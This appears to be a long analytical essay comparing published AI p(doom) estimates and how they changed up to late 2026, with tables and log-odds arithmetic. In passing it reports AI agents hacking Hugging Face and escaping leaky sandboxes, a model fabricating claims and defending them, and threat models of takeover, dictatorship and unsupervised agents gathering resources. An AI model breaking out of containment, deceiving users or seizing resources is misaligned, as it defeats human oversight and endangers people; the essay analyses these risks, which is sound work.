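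| Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, AI researchers | 2023 | Extinction or AI takeover, no deadline | About 1% |
| Marc Andreessen | March 2024 | "Doom", undefined | 0% |
| Yann LeCun | By March 2024 | "Doom", undefined | Under 0.01% |
| Yann LeCun | April 2026 | "Doom", undefined | "A lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" |
| 15, the software engineer who founded 15.ai | September 2026 | Extinction by 2100 | Under 1% |

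Compilers were still listing Booch's and Andreessen's figures in December 2026, but each figure comes from a single remark made in 2023 or 2024, so it can't show how either man reacted to the much stronger AI of 2026. The same is true of Belrose and Pope's 1%, which comes from an essay arguing that AI is easy to control. Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, treats the 1% first as the risk of extinction and later as the risk of a catastrophic takeover.

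Pope may have lowered his estimate before then. Readers of an earlier critique he wrote of Eliezer Yudkowsky recalled that he had guessed 5%. If both figures were for the same event, his estimate fell by 1.65 in log-odds. But the figure in the joint essay may be a compromise between its authors.

### What LeCun said as AI improved

LeCun has a much longer record, and his tone has hardly changed. In June 2023 he called the idea of an existential threat "preposterously ridiculous", according to Fortune (2023). That month he also told the BBC that fear of an AI takeover was "a projection of human nature on machines", as Digital Trends reported. In 2024 the Wall Street Journal asked him whether AI would become smart enough to threaten humanity, and he called the idea "complete B.S.", according to TechSpot.

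In September 2026 Axios wrote that AI had made "breathtaking leaps" within a single year in autonomy, hacking and the ability to speed up AI research.

LeCun's statements from 2026 show no sign of greater worry. In April he told a lecture audience that "AI sucks" and that language models fool people into thinking they are smart (Brown University, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026). A month later he said AI tools were "still not very good at reasoning" and wouldn't lead to human-level AI "for quite a while" (Axios, *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age*, 2026). In October he still wasn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity (Forlini, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, 2026).

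That headline is slightly misleading, because LeCun's "zero concerns" in the article are about recent incidents involving rogue AI agents, including one in July when OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. He gave no number, but someone compiling a list from the headline might enter 0%, which would look like a fall from his earlier figure.

He also seems to give almost no weight to worried colleagues. He told Forlini that Dario Amodei was "completely deluded", and he advised Axios' readers to ignore the heads of AI companies because they have an interest in exaggerating what their products can do. LeCun's own figure is under 0.01%. If he averaged percentages, giving Hinton's 10% a weight of one in 1,000 would be enough to bring it to 0.01%.

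### Asteroids and nuclear war

LeCun's two best-known comparisons set very different upper limits on the probability of doom. In the older one, which PauseAI and TechRadar both cite, doom is less likely than an asteroid wiping people out. The newer one compares doom with a nuclear holocaust. It became widely known when Scribner quoted it in September 2026, but LeCun had posted it on X on 21 April, judging by the timestamp in the post's identification number.

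In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord put the probability of an existential catastrophe within a century at about 1 in 1,000,000 for an asteroid or comet and about 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war. The term "nuclear holocaust" could also mean a war that most people survive. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters gave a median probability of 4% that nuclear weapons would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100.

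| Statement about AI doom | Published estimate for the comparison | Doom must be below |
|---|---|---|
| Less likely than an asteroid wiping people out | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0001% |
| Under 0.01% | None needed | 0.01% |
| Less likely than an existential catastrophe from nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Less likely than a nuclear war that kills a tenth of humanity | 4% | 4% |

By Ord's estimates, the highest probability consistent with LeCun's nuclear comparison is 1,000 times the highest consistent with his asteroid comparison, a difference of 6.9 in log-odds. If LeCun meant a nuclear war that kills a tenth of humanity, it is 40,000 times the asteroid figure.

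This doesn't show that he became more worried, because someone who had always put the probability at one in ten million could honestly have made every statement in the table. If by "a lot less likely" he meant ten times less likely, the last two limits fall to 0.01% and 0.4%, and the first of these matches the limit compilers have given him since 2024.

The older entry also combines two limits that don't match. A probability of 0.005%, for example, is under 0.01% but 50 times Ord's estimate for asteroids. LeCun may not have had a particular number in mind for either comparison. According to Scribner, LeCun thinks any guess about p(doom) is wild, and in everyday speech "less likely than an asteroid" just means "don't worry about it".

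The asteroid comparison rules out very little without a deadline. Impacts big enough to threaten humanity happen occasionally over hundreds of millions of years, so one is quite likely eventually.

People also disagree about what a nuclear holocaust would do. The economist Noah Smith told Shapira he would be surprised if launching every existing nuclear weapon killed more than 150 million people, less than 2% of humanity. He doesn't think it would come close to ending civilisation. Someone who agrees could consider nuclear war fairly likely and extinction by nuclear war almost impossible, so they would learn little about how safe AI is from the comparison "less likely than a nuclear holocaust".

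### Why better AI needn't raise a low figure

Critics have several reasons to think that recent AI progress is no more likely in a world heading for catastrophe than in a safe one. If so, it shouldn't raise their figures.

LeCun thinks today's methods won't lead to human-level intelligence. On this view, improvements in language models are no evidence that they will ever reach it. He also points out that AI researchers have a long history of expecting human-level machines too soon.

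His view of language models has become harder to defend. His argument in May 2026 rested partly on their poor reasoning, but by November AI systems had produced the hundreds of mathematical results that Paul Christiano cited as a sign of fast progress.

Even if LeCun is right about the limits of language models, his argument is mainly a reason to expect the danger later. His own company, AMI Labs, is trying to build systems that overcome those limits, and the probability that compilers attribute to him has no deadline. If he expects somebody to succeed eventually, he needs another reason to think the result will be safe.

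The reason is that people design AI systems, whereas evolution produced humans. Humans may want to dominate one another because of how they evolved, but engineers can build machines without that desire. If this argument convinces someone that advanced AI, once it exists, has a 0.01% chance of causing a catastrophe, their overall figure can't exceed 0.01%, even if they are certain it will arrive. Faster progress would therefore hardly change their figure.

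Marcus replied that developers obviously want to build a brilliant assistant with no wish to dominate, and that the question is whether they can. He said LeCun had given no hint of how to do it. This objection doesn't imply that disaster is near, and Marcus himself doesn't expect one soon. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), he told readers not to worry about extinction by 2030.

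Joseph Carlsmith argues that AI systems might seek power because it helps with almost any goal, so his argument doesn't depend on an evolved desire to dominate. To answer him, a critic has to show that engineers can reliably choose a system's goals, or at least limit what it will do to reach them.

Belrose and Pope pointed out that developers can inspect and change every number inside a language model, which nobody can do with a human brain. If a model were secretly planning murder, they argued, training would tend to dismantle the circuitry behind the plot and reuse it for something that improved performance. Developers can also reset a model's memory after each test, so it can't learn how they are testing it.

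Byrnes objected that these arguments apply only to AI trained roughly like today's language models. A system that kept learning while it worked, as a brain does, would be slightly different after every test. People can also hide a desire for years without their brains erasing it, so learning doesn't always remove secret plans.

He added that an easy way to control AI wouldn't help if some people didn't use it. They might want a more ambitious machine, think it wrong to build a servant, or be curious about what would happen. Belrose replied that good people have kept dangerous people more or less under control for millennia, and that good AI systems should do the same with rogue ones. Her argument depends on defending being easier than attacking, which she only weakly expected.

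LeCun's argument and Belrose and Pope's also partly undermine each other. If he is right that language models are a dead end, their evidence says little about whatever comes next. If they are right that future AI will resemble today's, his reason for expecting a long wait disappears. Suppose someone puts the risk at 1% if people train advanced AI like today's models and 10% if they don't, and sees a 30% chance of a different method. Their overall figure is

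0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 10% = 3.7%

which is well above the 1% in the essay.

On 9 September 2026, amid excitement about a proof concerning the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, the engineer known as 15 wrote on X that the proof was awesome but that 15's estimate of the probability of AI catastrophe "hasn't changed much". The next day 15 explained that humanity would "always find ways to intervene", even as AI became much more advanced. If that is true, progress alone is no reason for alarm, but its speed should still matter because people need time to notice a problem and agree on what to do.

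### Conviction or insensitivity to evidence

A common complaint about near-zero figures is that an estimate isn't a forecast if no evidence could change it. Andreessen's 0% literally can't change, because multiplying zero odds by any likelihood ratio still gives zero. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* calls his figure "a logical impossibility" because nobody can rule out an unprecedented event under untested conditions.

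That goes a bit too far, since the rules of probability allow a person to assign zero to something that could happen. It is still a bad idea, and statisticians advise against assigning exactly 0 or 1 to such claims. This advice is known as Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell, who asked the Church of Scotland to consider that it might be mistaken. Andreessen may have been rounding, since a spoken "zero" could easily mean anything under 0.5%.

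Booch's figure isn't quite zero, but taken literally it would be just as hard to change. He compared doom to all the oxygen in his room moving to a corner and suffocating him. A small room of 50 cubic metres contains about 2.6 × 10²⁶ oxygen molecules. If each has a one-in-eight chance of being in a particular eighth of the room, the probability that they are all there at once is

(1/8)^(2.6 × 10²⁶) ≈ 10^(−2.3 × 10²⁶)

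Written out, this figure has more than 200 trillion trillion zeros after the decimal point, and evidence with a likelihood ratio of a million would remove only six of them. He presumably just meant that the idea was absurd. Roman Yampolskiy's 99.999999% has the same problem at the other end of the scale, though far less severely.

LeCun's case is harder to judge because a very small probability can increase many times over and still be very small. Suppose he put the probability at one in a million in 2023 and then saw evidence with a likelihood ratio of 100. His probability would rise to about 0.01%, an increase of 4.6 in log-odds, and he would probably still tell reporters that he wasn't worried. To reach even 10%, he would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 111,000. Readers therefore can't tell from his unchanged tone whether he has ignored the evidence or weighed it carefully.

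He told Forlini that the rogue agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and that the sandboxes meant to contain them were "leaky and horribly designed". If a competent engineer would have expected those failures, they are weak evidence of how a well-contained system would behave.

But if he treats every incident as bad engineering and every new ability as a trick with language, it is hard to see what could change his mind. He could answer this objection by saying in advance what would worry him, perhaps an agent that breaks out of a well-built sandbox when nothing in its task gives it a reason to.

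After LeCun argued with Yudkowsky on Twitter in 2023, one reader suggested a more generous reading of LeCun's position, that the risk is very low today and people can reconsider if things start to look bleak. The reader also asked whether LeCun had ever claimed that the risk was below 0.1%. Under the generous reading, LeCun could change his estimate in response to evidence, but he would be assuming that the evidence will arrive in time.

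LeCun said in that exchange that a "hard takeoff", a very sudden jump to superintelligence, was "utterly impossible". If he gave such a jump a 1% chance of happening and a 50% chance of ending in catastrophe if it did, his probability of catastrophe from this danger alone would be 0.5%, at least 50 times the figure on the lists.

### Noah Smith's tenfold rise

Smith, who writes the blog Noahpinion, raised his figure sharply but kept his main argument. He appeared on Shapira's podcast in December 2025 and returned a couple of months later to explain what had changed.

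| Event | December 2025 | A couple of months later | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 0.1% | No separate figure | Unknown |
| Collapse of civilisation, or extinction | "Maybe" 1%, as he recalled it later | About 10% | 2.40 |
| Superintelligence kills everyone | Very unlikely | "Pretty much" the same | About none |

According to the episode's title, Smith's p(doom) "Just Shot Up 10x", but that increase applies only to the wider event in the second row. His old 0.1% and new 10% don't show a hundredfold rise, because the first was for extinction and the second includes disasters that people survive. Shapira suggested 5% for a collapse from which humanity never recovers, and Smith said he couldn't give a useful number for that, so his 10% isn't a probability of existential catastrophe.

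Smith still thinks a superintelligence would have little reason to kill people. He had focused on that danger in his earlier estimate, partly because writers like Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom did. After seeing what AI agents could do, he started to worry about an earlier stage, when AI is extremely capable but has no stable goals of its own. He compares AI at that stage to a genie that grants any wish. In his main scenario, an angry teenager tells jailbroken agents to design a deadly virus and order it from a laboratory.

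LeCun's design argument does not rule out this danger, because a machine with no desire to dominate anyone could still obey a murderer. Smith is frightened that agents do exactly what people ask, which LeCun finds reassuring.

Christiano, LeCun and Smith also interpret rogue agents differently, depending on which danger each has in mind. Christiano became more worried after recent incidents, while LeCun says they don't concern him. Before the Hugging Face attack, Smith told Shapira that seeing agents go off track lowers his p(doom). He reasoned that an agent that doesn't always obey might refuse a terrible order, and that small accidents give companies and governments a warning before a big one.

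Smith's change of mind is easier to trust than the exact number he reached. He asked several of the best AI models for estimates, which started at about 1.5%. He then "badgered" the models with further considerations until their estimates reached 10% and stopped rising. Because he argued in only one direction, the final figure mostly measures how far he could move the estimates. If he had spent as long arguing that AI was safe, they might have ended below 1.5%.

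He also looked at a 2023 study in which forecasters' answers clustered around zero and 10%, and concluded that people had "better act as if" the 10% group was right. That may be a sensible precaution, but a person can prepare for a 10% risk while believing the probability is lower.

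## Politics and governance as reasons for revising a figure

Zvi Mowshowitz and Gary Marcus raised their figures partly because of what governments and powerful people were doing, which can change the danger even if the technology stays the same. Joep Meindertsma, PauseAI's founder, bases his figure mostly on whether he thinks anybody will stop the technology in time. Noah Smith, by contrast, raised his after seeing what AI agents could do.

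| Person | Earlier figure | Later figure | Political reason | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zvi Mowshowitz | 60% (on Wikipedia, undated) | 70% (spring 2025) | Nobody is solving the problem of governing AI | 0.44 if he meant the same event |
| Zvi Mowshowitz | 70% (spring 2025) | 70%, leaning higher (September 2025) | US policy on chip exports and energy | None |
| Gary Marcus | "Vanishingly unlikely" (May 2025) | "Maybe 3%" (July 2025) | Elon Musk's power and weak regulation | Unknown |
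| Joep Meindertsma | 40% (early 2024) | 40% (May 2026) | The chance of a pause | None shown |

None of these figures has a deadline.

### How a political event changes an estimate

Politics can affect how likely a slowdown is, how careful developers are if nobody slows them down, and who ends up controlling the technology.

Imagine a forecaster who gives a slowdown a 30% chance. She puts the risk of an AI takeover at 10% with a slowdown and 40% without one. If people do keep control of AI, she sees a 10% chance that a small group will use it to set up a permanent dictatorship. Her overall probability of a takeover is then 31%, and her probability of either a takeover or a dictatorship is

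31% + 69% × 10% = 37.9%

Here is how four imaginary events might change her figures:

| Event | What she revises | Takeover | Takeover or dictatorship |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 31% | 37.9% |
| Rival governments sign a treaty | Chance of a slowdown, from 30% to 50% | 25% | 32.5% |
| A new law makes developers liable for what their systems do | Risk without a slowdown, from 40% to 30% | 24% | 31.6% |
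| A would-be autocrat wins an election | Chance of dictatorship, from 10% to 20% | 31% | 44.8% |
| One government takes over all advanced AI projects | Chance of a slowdown, from 30% to 60%, and of dictatorship, from 10% to 25% | 22% | 41.5% |

After the government takeover in the last row, her p(doom) has risen by nearly four points if she counts dictatorship as doom, and fallen by nine if she doesn't. People who agree about a political event can therefore revise their figures in opposite directions if they define doom differently.

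In *My AI Vibes are Shifting*, Nathan Young separates the risk that AI poses to any civilisation roughly like ours from the risk that comes from our particular situation. An election or a treaty can change only the second risk, so someone who thinks that almost every civilisation loses control of its AI has little reason to revise their figure in response to political news.

### A figure that depends on a pause

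Meindertsma's own figure appears to be 40%, since the note beside his name on PauseAI's list attributes the remaining 60% largely to a pause. The note also allows a rough estimate of how dangerous he thinks AI would be without a pause.

"Largely" presumably means more than half. If so, at least 30 of the 60 percentage points come from futures with a pause, and at most 30 come from futures where nobody pauses and things turn out well anyway. Assuming that a pause always prevents doom, his probability of doom without one is between

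40 / (40 + 30) = 57%

and 100%. This is a much more alarming view than 40% suggests. Somebody who shared his opinion of the technology but thought a pause was politically impossible would give a figure of at least 57%.

Other people make forecasts that depend on a political condition but don't estimate how likely that condition is. Paul Christiano's estimate of about 50% assumes that companies build AI as fast as possible, and Daniel Kokotajlo expects people to lose control of AI unless companies slow down substantially. Meindertsma's 40% includes his guess about whether a pause will happen, so it should change whenever that guess does.

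The chance of a pause implied by Meindertsma's estimate also depends on how well a pause would work. He told the podcast Clearer Thinking that pausing "buys us time to think". That time helps only if people use it well. Suppose 45 of the 60 percentage points he gives to avoiding catastrophe come from pausing. He would need to think a pause was 45% likely if every pause worked, or about 56% likely if one pause in five ended in catastrophe anyway.

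The number is convenient for a campaigner because it makes the danger look serious and the proposed remedy achievable. He may still be sincere, since people who believe both things are the most likely to start a campaign for a pause. But he is partly forecasting the success of his own work.

The note beside Meindertsma's name on PauseAI's list is the same in the May 2026 version as in an early draft from around March 2024. A figure that rests on a political forecast should probably have changed in that time. In November 2023, governments including China's had met at Bletchley Park in Britain to discuss AI safety, and the main laboratories had made commitments about managing risks. In *The Paris AI Anti-Safety Summit*, Mowshowitz described such meetings as perhaps the most promising step towards international coordination, but the one in Paris in February 2025 as mainly coordination against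 AI safety. Meindertsma may have found reasons for hope that balanced such setbacks, but it is more likely that nobody has edited the entry.

### Mowshowitz's rise to 70%

Mowshowitz writes about AI policy almost daily on his blog, Don't Worry About the Vase. In *Is o3 AGI?*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution recorded in spring 2025, he said his figure had "gone up to 0.7". He didn't give the earlier figure, but Wikipedia listed his estimate as 60%.

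The table still listed him at 60% that August, and it now dates his 70% to an interview published on 6 September 2025. In that interview he said the figure hadn't changed substantially. A reader relying on the table would therefore place the rise months too late, and might attribute it to the summer's political news, which came after he had reached 70%.

His reasons in the spring were both technical and political. OpenAI had just released its o3 model, which made things up and defended them when users objected. He thought models were becoming less aligned as companies used more reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for getting results. He was equally worried that people seemed determined not to solve the problem of steering the future together, which they would face even if AI behaved well.

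On his account, people could lose that future to a coup or to a dictator with superintelligent help. They could also lose it by giving everyone an obedient AI agent. Owners who give their agents more freedom get better results, so the least supervised agents would gain a growing share of the world's resources. Humans would eventually lack what they need to survive, even if no agent attacked anyone.

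Nobody can tell from his answer how much of the rise was political. Suppose that at 60% he gave alignment a 50% chance of failing, and put the risk of doom at 20% if it succeeded:

50% + 50% × 20% = 60%

He could reach 70% through a technical revision, by raising the probability of alignment failure to 62.5%, or through a political one, by doubling to 40% the risk that remains if alignment succeeds.

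He also said that model uncertainty and other people's greater optimism kept the 70% from going higher, so his independent impression was more pessimistic than that figure.

### Chips, windmills and one significant figure

In the September interview, *Zvi Mowshowitz on Longer Timelines, RL-induced Doom, and Why China is Refusing*, The Cognitive Revolution's host Nathan Labenz asked whether Mowshowitz's 70% estimate had come down at all. Mowshowitz said slightly longer timelines were good news, but bad news had outweighed them.

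Most of the bad news was political. The US government had legalized the sale of Nvidia's H20 chips to China, and he feared it would allow sales of the more powerful B30A next. He thought Nvidia had largely captured the government's policy on chip exports. The Department of Energy was also "actively going to war against windmills", and to a large extent against solar power and batteries, which he expected to leave the United States short of energy for a long time. He added one technical reason, the growing evidence that reinforcement learning harms alignment.

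The chip argument makes sense if a close race between the United States and China makes a slowdown harder. An American company that is two years ahead could stop for six months to test its systems and still lead, while one that is three months ahead would lose its lead. But Labenz said in his introduction that he either disagreed with Mowshowitz about the H20 sales or was extremely uncertain. According to Mowshowitz's summary, the US government argued that selling more chips would spread American technology. All three positions concern the same sales, so the sales alone don't determine whether a person should raise or lower their probability.

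The energy argument is weaker as a reason for expecting doom. An electricity shortage would also hold back American data centres and might delay dangerous systems, and Mowshowitz had just described delay as good news. A shortage raises the risk only if the harm from China catching up is greater than the benefit of slower American progress. He may well believe it is, but he didn't make the comparison. Some of his answer reads more like criticism of the government than an estimate of how its policies affect the chance of catastrophe.

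In the end he didn't revise the figure. He told Labenz that it was leaning higher but "not enough to move to 0.8", and that nobody should give a p(doom) to more than one significant figure.

A rule like that hides a lot of politics. Suppose he puts doom at 75% if governments and companies carry on as they are and at 50% if they behave with ordinary prudence. With a 20% chance of prudence, his figure is

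0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 75% = 70%

If good news raised the chance of prudence to 35%, the result would be 66%, and he would still say 70%. Rounding also obscures the size of his rise from 60% to 70%. This is the smallest change he reports, and it could reflect a move from 64% to 66% or from 56% to 74%.

### Why he was still at 70% in 2026

Mowshowitz was still reasoning from a p(doom) of 70% on 4 August 2026, when he recorded The Cognitive Revolution's *Pick Your Poison*. Labenz asked him about David Dalrymple, whose estimate had fallen to under 5%. Mowshowitz replied that his own figure wouldn't be that low even if somebody told him alignment was perfectly solved. If a 95% chance of solving alignment leaves a 5% chance of doom from misaligned systems, then total p(doom) is at least 5%, because the risks from aligned systems add to that.

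As an example of what could go wrong, he described a world where everybody has a superintelligence that does exactly what its user wants, with no concern for anyone else, and freely available models are as good as the companies' own. That kind of success, he said, "would not make me update down from 70%". For him, then, a large part of the danger is political, and better engineering alone can't remove it.

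He doesn't think politics offers an easy solution either. If one group controls superintelligence, that group can slow down, keep some decisions for humans and ignore ruthless competitors, but everyone else has to trust it. If nobody is in control, competition pushes people to hand more decisions to AI. He thinks most people ignore whichever danger they understand less well. The imaginary forecaster who lowered her estimate of takeover risk while raising her estimate of dictatorship risk faced the same choice between these two dangers.

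Mowshowitz also has a narrower view than most of what counts as a slowdown. That summer, employees of AI companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter about slowing development. Mowshowitz thought that delaying the public release of new models might not slow development at all, and that it would widen the gap between the systems companies use internally and the ones outsiders can examine. He would rather limit training runs and the computing power available to unreleased models, because he is most afraid of a model that helps train its successor in a month, and then of a successor that does the same in a week. The press could therefore report a law that delayed releases as a slowdown without the law giving him any reason to lower his figure.

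He was more hopeful about making developers strictly liable when their AI does something that would be a crime if a person did it deliberately. He also wanted to let laboratories test each other's models and make safety agreements without fear of breaking competition law. Both measures would make developers more careful, though he did not estimate how much either would reduce the risk.

The day before the recording, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, had written that "with even moderate prudence" things would probably go extraordinarily well. Mowshowitz disagreed, and thought there would be a large chance of disaster even if people did almost everything right, unless there was nearly unprecedented international cooperation. The two could therefore agree about how well governments were behaving and still differ greatly about the risk of disaster.

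Mowshowitz's tone became more varied in the autumn. On 20 November, writing about Christiano's interview, he thought companies would probably not slow down significantly. Six days later, in *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he thanked the growing number of people "rallying to fight the good fight" and was glad that humanity did not "yet seem doomed". By 3 December he was writing about Dario Amodei's five-part proposal for AI legislation. In *AI #197* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he was pleased that people had started to discuss what they would do with an aligned superintelligence, but complained that "'Handover is not the plan' is not a plan."

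Someone could cite the Thanksgiving message as evidence that political attention had lowered his p(doom), or cite his remarks before and after it as evidence that it hadn't. He gave no probability in any of them, and a holiday message is an especially unreliable source for a forecast.

### Marcus and one powerful man

Marcus told Liron Shapira in May 2025 that catastrophe seemed likely but literal extinction very improbable, because humans are resourceful, genetically diverse and spread all over the world. Two months later, in *Why my p(doom) has risen, dramatically*, he put his figure at "maybe 3% now", much higher than a month earlier.

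He described his earlier estimate only as "vanishingly unlikely". If he meant 1%, the rise to 3% is a change of 1.12 in log-odds. If he meant 0.1%, the change is 3.43, and if he meant one in 10,000, it is 5.73. "Dramatically" could describe any of these changes, though the estimate rose by at most three percentage points.

Before July, Marcus had mostly feared people who misuse AI. He expected that someone making biological weapons at home, for example, might do great damage, but that others would stop them long before they killed everyone. He then considered what kind of person could do much worse. The traits he listed included worldwide reach, influence over governments and the flow of information, devoted followers, a taste for risk, and a powerful, poorly controlled AI system, and he concluded that Musk already had them.

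The events behind this took place within several days. At the launch of xAI's Grok 4 on 9 July, Musk said he would want to be alive to see what happens even if AI turns out badly. Grok had been producing antisemitic messages and praising Hitler, which xAI attributed to a few small changes with unexpected effects. Marcus inferred that the company was aligning its models by trial and error. It also appeared to have skipped, or done badly, the safety checks that other developers carry out before a release. While Marcus was drafting his post, the Washington Post reported that the US Defense Department had begun using Grok.

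These reasons mainly concern carelessness and who controls the technology. Marcus pointed out that most other companies' language models didn't behave like Grok unless people made a focused effort to make them do so, so he did not treat the episode as a discovery about AI in general. He blamed the lack of regulation for letting one careless company matter so much, and called for liability, audits and international treaties.

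The evidence for carelessness is much stronger than the evidence for a path to extinction. Marcus himself put the chance of Musk deploying a billion robots this decade near zero, and the chance for the next decade not much higher. He thought Grok was a long way from human-level AI and Musk's political influence was shrinking quickly. If he was right, most of his 3% must come from later decades, other powerful people or dangers he had already considered.

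His post also shifts from everyone dying at the start to an AI that causes "significant harm to the world" at the end. The 3% probably refers to extinction or something close to it. It can't refer to significant harm, because he had already considered catastrophe likely in May.

Marcus said he would be reassured if the armed forces stopped putting language models into their systems, researchers found better methods of alignment, or Musk again became as worried as he was in 2014. Marcus's figure depends so much on Musk's behaviour that it might fall as quickly as it rose. Marcus's 2026 advice not to worry about extinction by 2030 doesn't show that his figure fell, because the advice is compatible with 3% over a longer period.

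### When political attention lowers a figure

Liam Robins is the best-documented case of someone becoming more hopeful because of political attention. It raised his estimate for one item in his flow chart, the chance that people will stop a misaligned AGI in time. His overall probability of catastrophe still rose, for other reasons.

Robins was encouraged by the attention that AI incidents had received, but by September 2025 Mowshowitz thought society was dismissing the evidence from them and moving on. When Labenz suggested that spring that a small disaster might act as a warning, Mowshowitz replied that "the warning shots are constantly coming at us". He considered it very lucky that models misbehaved so openly and did so little harm.

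He saw the same risk in OpenAI's Hugging Face incident in July 2026. The test environment had internet access and nobody had been watching it closely, so people could blame the incident on incompetence and ignore the AI system's attempt to break in. Robins and Mowshowitz disagree more about how governments react when frightened than about how AI behaves.

Dalrymple's estimate fell for reasons other than politics. According to a listing for his July 2026 interview on Cognitive Revolution, he no longer considers global coordination on safe AI plausible. He is instead relying on well-aligned AI systems to recognise what is good and work together against dangerous ones. If he thinks doom is 4% likely with coordination and 5% likely without it, giving up on coordination can raise his figure by at most one percentage point. A person can be pessimistic about politics and still have a low p(doom)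 if they don't expect governments to be the ones who prevent disaster.

### Reasons that come after the number

People usually explain a revision after making it, and recent news is the easiest explanation to give. Mowshowitz's estimate was already 70% when Labenz asked him about it in September, so he cited that summer's political news. If Labenz had asked in a month full of alarming experiments, Mowshowitz might have given a mostly technical explanation for the same number. He also named several causes without saying how much each one mattered.

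A person's estimate can also influence their political views. In the post where he lowered his estimate, Young wrote that AI is something to focus on and understand, not necessarily something to push to slow down in the next two years. Someone who has become less worried for other reasons will see less need for regulation, and may then find the lack of it less alarming.

A political explanation is more convincing when the person commits to it before the event. Andrew Critch did this in 2023, when he said how much higher his figure would be without a major international effort on AI. Anyone can check whether such an effort takes place and then ask him for a new number. Meindertsma's note allows a similar test, because his 40% should fall almost to zero if governments agree to a lasting pause.

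## Whether estimates gathered between 10 and 25 percent

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk and Dario Amodei have all given figures between 10% and 25%. Journalists quote these figures so often that informed opinion can seem to have settled in that range. The question is whether prominent people's estimates moved towards it after 2023.

Estimates could appear to have gathered between 10 and 25 percent for three reasons. People who used to give higher or lower figures may have moved into that range. People who joined the debate later may have started inside it. Or journalists may mostly be quoting people whose estimates were always in that range.

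### Counting the entries

Wikipedia's table had 39 entries on 5 December 2026, many of them ranges or bounds. Under a strict rule, an entry is inside the band only if every number it allows is between 10% and 25% inclusive. Amodei's 10–25% passes, but the journalist Kevin Roose's 5–15% doesn't. Evan Hubinger's "over 10%" doesn't either, since it could mean 90%. The table has two figures for Hinton, and this count uses the 10–20% that newspapers usually print.

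| Group | Below 10% | 10–25% | 50% or more | Can't be placed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety researchers | 0 | 0 | 11 | 2 | 13 |
| Founders and heads of major AI developers | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| Everyone else | 6 | 6 | 1 | 6 | 19 |
| **All entries** | **6** | **8** | **13** | **12** | **39** |

Only eight of the 39 entries are inside the 10–25% band, and considerably more are at 50% or above. No entry lies entirely between 25% and 50%. If all 12 entries that can't be placed belonged in the band, it would hold 20 entries, or just over half.

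Replacing each range with its midpoint doesn't help much, because the count depends on how the midpoint is calculated. Ordinary midpoints add only Roose, at 10%, for a total of nine. Midpoints in log-odds leave him out but turn each range of 5–50% into about 19%, which adds Scott Aaronson, Shane Legg and Emmett Shear, for a total of 11.

None of the 13 safety researchers has an estimate clearly between 10 and 25 percent. The group includes people whose main work is making AI safe or studying its dangers, but who belongs in it is debatable. Adding Bengio and Toby Ord, who also work on the risk, would put two out of 15 in that range.

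The 11 high figures make the gap look larger than it is, though, because some of them are for a different question. Paul Christiano's figure for AI takeover alone was 22%, which is within the 10–25% band, and Geoffrey Irving's and Max Tegmark's figures are conditional. Eight of the other ten researchers still gave 70% or more.

### The same eight people

If estimates had been gathering between 10 and 25 percent, that band's share of the table should have grown. The counts below come from four versions of the table. The corrected columns use December's readings for Hinton, Bengio, Musk and Holden Karnofsky throughout, because editors had changed those cells even though none of the four had made a new statement.

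| Version | Entries | 10–25%, as printed | 10–25%, corrected | 50% or more, as printed | 50% or more, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 21 | 6 | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| August 2025 | 33 | 6 | 8 | 14 | 12 |
| March 2026 | 31 | 6 | 8 | 12 | 10 |
| December 2026 | 39 | 8 | 8 | 13 | 13 |

After the corrections, the 10 to 25 percent band contains the same eight people from August 2025 onwards: Amodei, Bengio, Vitalik Buterin, Lex Fridman, Hinton, Lina Khan, Musk and Ord. In Wikipedia's table as printed, the band seems to gain two people between March and December 2026. Its share of the table fell from a third in the May 2025 version to a fifth in December 2026. None of the five safety researchers listed in May 2025 was in the band.

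Estimates from people new to the table show no sign of gathering between 10% and 25%. Eighteen people in the December table weren't in it in May 2025, and only one of them, Fridman, has an entry in that range. Seven are at 50% or more, two are below 10%, and the other eight can't be placed. Not all eighteen were new to the debate, since Legg gave his figure in 2011.

Six of the eight also gave figures in the band too early to support the claim. Ord published his 10% in 2020, and Amodei, Bengio, Hinton, Khan and Buterin had given theirs by the end of 2023. Buterin's post saying "around 0.1" dates from November 2023, according to the references in Wikipedia's August 2025 version. For the other two, Musk and Fridman, the table has no earlier figure that would show a move into the band.

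### Who moved into the band

A better test is to follow people who gave one estimate by the end of 2023 and another later, for roughly the same event. Seven prominent people did this, although several never defined the event carefully.

| Person | By the end of 2023 | Latest figure | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10% | 10–20% | Stayed inside |
| Dario Amodei | 10–25% | 25% | Stayed inside |
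| Vitalik Buterin | About 10% | 12% | Stayed inside |
| Scott Alexander | About 33% | About 20% | Entered from above |
| Andrew Critch | 80% | 85% | Stayed above |
| Zvi Mowshowitz | 60% | 70% | Stayed above |
| David Dalrymple | "The seventies" | Under 5% | Went from above to below |

Hinton's row leaves out the 1% in the El País headline.

Three people stayed in the band and nobody left it. Of the four who started outside, only Alexander moved in. This is far too few people to rule out a general movement. If half of all prominent people outside the band had moved into it, a random sample of four would still include at most one of them about 31% of the time. These four aren't a random sample either, since people whose opinions changed noticeably are more likely to have been asked again.

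The result also depends on the dates chosen. Noah Smith would count as a second person entering the band, because his estimate for the collapse of civilisation rose from about 1% to about 10%, but he gave both figures after 2023. Dan Hendrycks left the band when his estimate rose from about 20% to over 80%, but that had happened by July 2023.

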